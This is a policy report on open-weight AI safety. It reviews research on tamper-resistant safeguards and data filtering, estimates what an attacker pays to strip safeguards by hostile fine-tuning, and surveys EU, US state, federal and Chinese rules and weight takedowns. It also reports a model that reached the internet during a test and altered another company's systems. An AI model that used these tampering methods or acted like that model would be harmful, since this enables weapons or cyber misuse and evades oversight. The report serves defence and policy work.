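In August 2025, OpenAI found that none of the models it tested, including gpt-oss, could get through a simulated network. Less than a year later, in July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The testers used the hosted version, and Moonshot AI's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks, so an attacker who downloaded the weights would have had little to remove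 for this kind of misuse.

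## Safeguards built to survive retraining

Before publishing weights, a developer can try to make retraining slow or expensive. Researchers usually measure this resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps have usually been enough to undo safety training. To raise that number, researchers either train a model against simulated tampering or keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data.

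### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage and the model still handles harmless text as before. In the main experiments, the program repeated this cycle 750 times.

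In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × E[D(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × U(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and D is high if the attacked model is still dangerous. E is the average over many different attacks. U is high if the model has become worse at ordinary tasks. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts, and for biology the researchers set them to 4 and 1. The formula includes the second term because a model with random weights would resist tampering perfectly but be useless.

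The choice of D mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried an obvious option, making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would have succeeded. They got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

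TAR was tested on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best of the other defences, the score rose back to 61.3% after the attacks. Results in chemistry and cybersecurity were similar.

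This protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. And TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, the ones a home user can most easily run.

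Defences of this kind have tended to perform worse in outside tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### TamperBench

Researchers had also tested their defences in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In February 2026, *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, applied the same tests to many of these defences. It covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

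The nine kinds of tampering included fine-tuning on harmless data, several forms of fine-tuning on harmful data, and one method that changes the model's internal signals while it runs. For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities poses little threat.

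Harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The version with TAR did best among the defended models, and its highest score was 0.12 below the undefended original's. But even before tampering, it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

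The researchers then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters, but none survived retraining. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences ruined the Llama models' general abilities and still left their harmfulness at 0.70 or more. In smaller tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, which suggests that being larger doesn't protect a model either.

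Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. This may help a business that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing a few harmful examples in them, but a determined attacker would train for longer.

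In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and another defence were also weak against changes that need no retraining.

These safeguards probably fail because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

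### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering biology relevant to building a weapon out of the training data makes a safeguard last longer.

The filtering started with a list of suspicious terms that an AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the documents. A small AI classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The screening used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

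The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For a strictly filtered model, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. For another, they used the classifier to restore some harmless science to the final stage.

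Many of the standard test questions can be guessed from the answer options, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. They still did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

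The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about it. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other defences. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on customer-service conversations therefore won't accidentally teach it weapons biology.

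One attempt to improve on filtering failed. The researchers added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the facts harder to learn later, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### What filtering can't do

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use knowledge supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A further safeguard added after training stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful document in the prompt at the same time.

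How much this matters is disputed. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. But a model can search more widely than a person, and OpenAI attributed much of the gain from its hostile retraining of gpt-oss to web browsing. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a field may search it badly, as human novices do, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

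Filtering also suits facts better than general skills or habits. Toxic language requires no specialised knowledge, and removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise facts found in a small share of the documents. By contrast, most of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to find and fix its flaws, so a developer that removed this material would have a model few programmers wanted. Filtering therefore offers the least protection against cyberattacks, an area where open-weight models have improved quickly.

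Filters make mistakes even in biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98% of the targeted material, but only 44% of what it removed was on target. A large developer might be reluctant to throw away that much good science. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also performed far worse than commercial models of the same size, so their unchanged general scores don't prove that filtering would leave a leading model's general performance intact. As an alternative to filtering, *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining the targeted knowledge to a removable part of the model.

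### Whether models can relearn more slowly

More precise filtering seems to survive more retraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filters with an unlearning method on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing the unlearning, while undoing one that removed individual tokens took 13 times as much. The small advantage for whole-document filtering suggests that the large advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not appear everywhere.

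Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at the unwanted subject from the start. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 113 million parameters, it needed three times as much. General performance barely changed, but knowledge of biology, the closest neighbouring subject, declined somewhat.

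However, the twentyfold increase is from a small number, and the result is still small. The larger model caught up after 2.1 million tokens, which would be fewer than 70 steps of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments measured different things, so this doesn't show that the newer method is weaker. It does show why a multiple of some earlier defence is a poor measure of how much work an attacker faces.

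*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that even filtering that leaves no trace of the excluded data in the weights doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn that material afterwards, so a developer would have to test each model.

### What resistance costs an attacker

The number of steps matters to an attacker mainly because of the time and money they take. On rented chips:

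cost = steps × hours per step × price per hour

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took close to 10 hours on a single H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. That is about 3.6 seconds per step. At their assumed rent of $5 an hour, attacking the most durable safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. The table applies the same time per step and hourly rent to other numbers of steps.

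| Steps withstood | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes | $0.50 |
| 500 (most attacks on TAR) | 30 minutes | $2.50 |
| 5,000 | 5 hours | $25 |
| 10,000 (*Deep Ignorance*) | 10 hours | $50 |
| 2 million | 12 weeks | $10,000 |

An attacker in a hurry could rent eight chips and finish 5,000 steps in about 40 minutes for roughly the same $25. A safeguard that survives thousands of steps can therefore still fail within minutes and for tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues warn. Larger models cost more because the computing for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter model would still cost only about $230. Someone who retrains a small model at home pays for electricity and waits longer.

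Maiwald and colleagues found similar costs with models they trained on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. The filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at an assumed $4 an hour.

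None of these sums would deter someone who has already bought a $3,500 computer. A cost of $10,000 would deter most individuals, but to impose it at these prices, the safeguard would have to withstand 2 million steps, 200 times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. The cost a safeguard can impose is also limited, because an attacker willing to spend as much as the original training cost could train a model without safeguards. At the same rates, training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on all 550 billion tokens would cost only about $90,000. The limit is higher for larger models, because training them costs far more.

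The computing cost excludes the training text, which may be the main obstacle. Removing refusals takes only a small number of harmful examples, but teaching a model scientific knowledge it lacks takes a large and accurate collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection, and report that producing it, along with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. A novice would also struggle to judge whether the documents, or the retrained model's answers, were accurate. Filtering is therefore a much better defence against an individual working alone than the $50 computing cost suggests, at least where the dangerous material is hard to collect.

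But one capable group could remove this obstacle for everyone else by publishing the documents or the retrained model. A person can also avoid a well-protected model by downloading a comparable one without such protection. A safeguard on one model therefore does little unless the developers of its closest rivals adopt something similar.

### What developers do at present

Few developers of open-weight models appear to build safeguards meant to survive retraining. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025, as of that October. In six, developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a whole section, but some of them were describing later stages of training, and filtering helps most in the initial stage. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss had a reported test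 of hostile retraining. Developers may use safeguards they haven't published, but outsiders can't check those.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compiled a table of eight leading companies that gives the same impression. Anthropic had published no weights, and the entries for the other seven all read "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The table evidently doesn't count ordinary data filtering, since Google and OpenAI both reported using it.

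A developer's report that it filtered training data doesn't show that the filtering worked. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering is better established among specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues give two open-weight examples, ESM3-open and Evo 2. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2's excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues' own results suggest that anyone with the right data can fill such gaps with modest resources.

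The most recent sign of change is Z.AI's joint framework of November 2026, in which Tse and colleagues call testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights. They want those tests to cover other modifications too, such as merging or compressing models. They rank data filtering among the most durable defences and regard tamper-resistant training as promising but not yet robust. They report that outside security partners evaluated Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 before the company published its weights, but don't mention any test of what the model could do after hostile retraining.

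Developers have little commercial reason to do more to make safeguards survive retraining. Customers would notice if a method like TAR lowered a model's general accuracy by ten points, but few would see the benefit. Laws that require tests before release could change these incentives.

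## Tests and conditions before weights are published

A developer can decide who gets a model only until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can run more tests, repair a weak safeguard, delay the release or offer the model only through its own servers. Afterwards, anyone may have a copy and pass it on, and Özcan and colleagues describe such a release as having no undo button.

Governments also lose their options when weights are published. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order worked because the models were hosted. If the company had already published the weights, the same order would have closed its download page but left existing copies usable.

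### What a duty before release would involve

A useful test examines the model as an attacker would use it. The developer's staff remove its refusals, connect it to the web and other tools, perhaps train it further in biology or hacking, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. A test of the unaltered model mainly measures refusals, which someone else can remove for tens of dollars.

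The cost of such a test depends on the attacker it imitates. A university can afford to remove a model's refusals and repeat the tests, but not to imitate an attacker with a budget of a million dollars or more. Most of the added danger OpenAI found in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so a rule could require the cheaper test from every developer of a capable model and the more expensive one from only the largest developers.

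Testing a model protects people only if some result would stop its release. A risk limit sets that result in advance, such as a score on a biology test above which a developer may not publish the model. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard of this kind in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Developers can also release a model in stages. They can offer it through their own servers first, then give the weights to selected researchers and defenders, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Just Security reports that the company released the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and the weights on 27 July. Outsiders can run standard tests on a hosted model in eleven days, but they need the weights to find out much about what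 it can do after retraining.

If a model exceeds the limit, the developer has to withhold the weights but can keep the model hosted or publish a less capable one. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to provide credible evidence, before publishing, that the risks can be effectively mitigated. No known safeguard withstands determined retraining, so for a model near the frontier, the developer would mostly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

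### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to "providers", meaning those who develop such a model and place it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer that forbids dangerous uses may lose the exemption.

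The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. *GPAI models* notes that the law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Providers of these models have further duties whether or not they publish the weights. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

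Adversarial testing means attacking the model to find its weaknesses, but Article 55 does not specify retraining as one of the attacks. It does cover risks that may stem from the model's use, and anyone who publishes weights can foresee that people will use altered copies. A provider that tested only the original would therefore have trouble defending its assessment, though the Commission would still have to make that argument against a particular company. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act helps somewhat. Özcan and colleagues report that it directs open-weight developers towards safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

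The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing (European Commission, *Article 93*). With open weights, a recall would reach only the copies the provider itself distributes.

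### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws with nearly identical definitions. Each law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and puts most duties on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Publishing weights counts as a release under these laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve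 the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 does not require a test with the safeguards removed, or forbid publishing a model that fails one. In effect, the law turns a company's promises into obligations. A large developer that includes hostile retraining tests in its framework and then skips them faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because there is no penalty for skipping tests the developer never promised, a cautious lawyer might advise against promising them.

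The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but can't use the common excuse that a rival's open-weight model already provides them.

The rules on reporting incidents fit open weights badly. Developers must report an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open-weight licence usually authorises modification. They must also report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, but they would first have to discover that an altered copy of their model was involved.

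New York came closer to setting a risk limit. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature because she thought the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition and replaced the whole article with a version modelled on California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

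The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A new state office may consider further reporting requirements. The office might be able to use this power to require developers to publish the results of tampering tests, without another statute.

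Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The House had passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The law adds an annual independent audit from 2028, in which auditors see the developer's unredacted documents and report whether it has substantially complied with the law (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They audit the company's procedures and do not have to test the model, so a developer could pass every audit and still publish a model that is dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

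The three laws set fines only for large developers. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish a short report about its model, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. The fines are small relative to the revenue of even the largest companies. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.006% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

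### The federal framework

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration has published little about how the framework operates and was still withholding details in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

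The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a group of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, regards the framework as voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention.

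MacCarthy illustrates the problem with two models from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which could therefore avoid the government's review under the framework as MacCarthy describes it.

| Rule | Who is bound | Test with safeguards removed | Maximum penalty |
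|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | Providers of general-purpose models, with two of four duties lifted for open-source ones | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of the most advanced models, open or closed, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Adversarial testing required, retraining not specified | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
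| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal framework | Nobody is legally bound, and open weights are apparently excluded | Not public | None set |

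### Models below the thresholds

Many of the models that people can run at home probably fall below these thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little over half the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one.

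Some much larger models may also fall outside the state laws. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. By the same rule, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens, but 10^26 only after 160 trillion, and developers of leading open-weight models have usually reported training on tens of trillions. This estimate is rough because the laws also count the computation in later training, which can be substantial. Kimi K3 appears to fall well within the EU's rules for systemic risk and possibly outside all three American laws.

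Distillation widens this gap, because the state laws count the computation a developer spends on its own model and do not mention the computation used to train the model it learned from. California's legislature recognized part of the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. A threshold based on measured ability would cover more of the models that matter, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the testing rule applied.

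### Making market access depend on tests

Just Security proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer could offer a model in the United States only after it had passed safety tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. The tests would apply to every capable model, open or closed, American or foreign. A model that passed could still be taken off the market if later testing found a flaw.

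The proposal responds to a dispute about Chinese models. After the release of Kimi K3, US officials accused Moonshot AI of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies, and discussed restrictions on Chinese models. A group of 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and others, asked the government to preserve access to open models "with proportionate safeguards". Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants action against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Just Security would use trade law to address distillation and testing to address safety. It argues that a rule treating Chinese weights as risky and American ones as safe would be protectionism disguised as a safety measure.

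Just Security cites NIST's published assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that testing foreign models is feasible. China could hardly object in principle, since it screens models before anyone may offer them to the Chinese public. It is still undecided who should run the American tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry body like the one that regulates US stockbrokers, while the proposed Great American AI Act would have a federal centre oversee a network of approved auditors.

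MacCarthy makes a similar case and answers the objection that testing is pointless when users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. But the provider of a hosted model has some chance of noticing such an attempt, and a certificate for a model with its refusals intact would reveal little about the copy on a criminal's computer. A stronger reply is that testers could remove the refusals first, which would answer most of the objection because they would then be measuring what the criminal would have.

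He also accepts that tests have no force unless the government bans the models that fail. Whether the government could enforce a ban on hosting or using those models is a separate question from whether it can stop a developer from publishing them.

### The case against

Open-weight developers are less able than others to pay for testing, because they give away the product that would have to cover the cost. Hedlin notes that some already struggle to raise capital for this reason. The revenue threshold in the state laws protects small companies, and New York exempts in-state universities that do academic research on AI models. Hedlin would prefer to pay developers for safety. Under this proposal, the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. That could cover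 the cost of hostile testing, but it would not constrain a developer that doesn't want the money.

Keeping weights private because of a test result would limit research. Under all three state laws, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and Illinois also exempts research. As a compromise, a developer could therefore share the weights with chosen laboratories without publishing them. But the developer would then be choosing its own critics, and a graduate student without connections would get no access. That loss would be hard to justify for small models with little dangerous ability, which is a good reason to base any limit on ability and set it high.

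The hardest objection to answer is that tests miss some flaws. Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the breach on 5 August. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise discovered their models' break-ins days or weeks after they happened, according to Just Security. A company that learns of a flaw four weeks after releasing a hosted model can still correct it, but if these models had been open-weight, the flawed versions would have stayed in circulation. Just Security's remedy for late discoveries is to withdraw the model from the market. This works for hosted services and for businesses that obey the law, but it doesn't affect copies already saved on home computers.

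A regulator can allow for this by setting the limit below the level it considers dangerous, leaving a margin for better tools and techniques developed later. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. If it is too small, some dangerous models will get through, and if it is too large, domestic developers will withhold weights while foreign ones publish something equivalent. Hedlin thinks an American withdrawal from open weights would make everyone less safe for that reason.

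### Three developers

How far any of these rules can be enforced depends on where the developer is and what it has to lose.

A large American company that wants to publish weights, as Meta does, is known to the authorities, has property they can seize, and cannot publish in secret. Open weights also make its claims easier to check, because a regulator can download the model, remove the refusals and repeat the tests without the company's help. SB 53 penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest report could damage the company's reputation, if not its finances. The weakness is that a developer may publish the required report at the same moment as the weights, and none of the state laws lets an official block the release. The EU's rules are somewhat better, since developers must notify the Commission when they know they are working on one of the most advanced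 models. A pre-release duty would work well against a large American company if legislators added a limit and a waiting period.

A Chinese company with American and European customers is harder to control but still has business to lose there. In the EU, supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market even if it is free, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. California's law, SB 53, does not specify a location, and lawyers disagree about its reach. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, while A&O Shearman ties California's law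 to training in California.

Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the country would be slow at best. The better threat is exclusion from the market, which gives a company that earns a lot from American subscribers good reason to submit its models for testing. But a company that earns little from them can close its American service and keep publishing weights, which American cloud companies may then host for customers who never paid the developer.

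That company would have had no domestic customers, like a foreign state laboratory or a group of volunteers who give their weights away. A non-commercial release may not count as placing a model on the EU market. Even if a law did apply, regulators would have no sales to block and nothing to seize. MacCarthy considers developers and facilities beyond the reach of US law to be the real enforcement problem, and he proposes international cooperation to address it. Only such a developer's own government can impose a test before release.

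### What China requires

Most of the leading open-weight models are developed in China. According to Just Security, developers there must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content controls before they offer it to the public. The main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Özcan and colleagues find that these rules apply to both open and closed models, but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with tests for unexpected abilities.

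Article 2 of the Measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A company therefore needs approval to run a chatbot in China, but the rules largely do not cover the danger from a retrained copy of its weights in another country. The screening also appears to cover only the unaltered model.

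Chinese companies have begun to go further than the law requires. Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia AI is voluntary, but it includes testing under hostile fine-tuning and sets a higher standard than any of the American laws.

China could make such a test compulsory more easily than the United States could, because Chinese developers already file their models with a regulator. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more influence over whether China does so if it required the same tests of its own open-weight developers. Hedlin adds that the two countries will agree on standards more easily if both have frontier open-weight models that the standards would cover. Biological weapons are probably the best place to start, because neither government gains if a stranger with a home computer learns to make them. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach because both governments carry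 out hacking themselves.

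## Control over distributing and using published weights

Officials in Washington were already discussing how to discourage American companies from using Kimi K3 when Moonshot AI published the model's weights on 27 July 2026. Once weights are public, a government can still put pressure on the sites that store them, the cloud companies that run them and the businesses that build on them, but it has much less control over a person with a private copy.

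### Where the file goes

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, which can easily remove a model by deleting its page. Programs that fetch the model from that address then stop working. But other users soon upload compressed, converted and fine-tuned versions of a popular model under their own names, as hudabey did with Kimi K3, and these stay up until somebody reports them.

A hosting site can find exact copies of a model by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses every quantized or retrained version. To identify those, the site relies largely on what uploaders choose to disclose. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House select committee on China to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models, compares the problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment.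 Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, and inspectors could find it. Models are harder to find because people can rename them and build them into products that don't disclose where they came from.

An order to an American site also does not apply to foreign sites. Alibaba runs a similar platform in China, ModelScope, which carries many of the same models.

File sharing is even harder to stop. With BitTorrent, the most common system, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. A user needs only a short link, which contains a hash for checking that the file is genuine. Some developers have used BitTorrent themselves, including the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting such a link on X.

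The last stage is a private copy on somebody's disk, which the authorities can remove only by finding the person and seizing the machine. A home connection of 100 megabits a second can download a 20 GB file for a 32-billion-parameter model in under half an hour, and all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 in about a day and a half. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, or roughly 100,000 a day. Many of those were probably automatic repeat downloads by the same companies, but even a takedown on the first day would have left thousands of copies in private hands.

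### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits illegal material, sexual content involving children and code for breaking into computers, among other things. The site evidently does not treat a model's lack of refusals as a violation. Casper could find about 7,000 altered models there with a keyword search because their makers advertise the change in the name. Banning all of them would turn away people who use them for fiction or security testing, and would lead other uploaders to choose names that don't reveal the change.

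The best-known attempt to remove published weights involved Meta's first Llama model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and some pages came down. The torrent kept working, and within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops.

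In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. Copies survived elsewhere, but the model was never widely used. The block may have helped limit its use, although GPT-4chan was also a weak model that few people had reason to want.

Demand greatly affects whether a model stays available after it is removed from a site. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image generators, from its Hugging Face account. Software that relied on Runway's page broke, and users uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users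 had reuploaded them.

In all these cases a persistent person could still get the model. Nobody seems to have counted how many others gave up looking for it. The argument for takedowns depends on that number. The payment companies' role in the Civitai case also shows that a site may respond faster to a threat to its income than to a complaint about its content.

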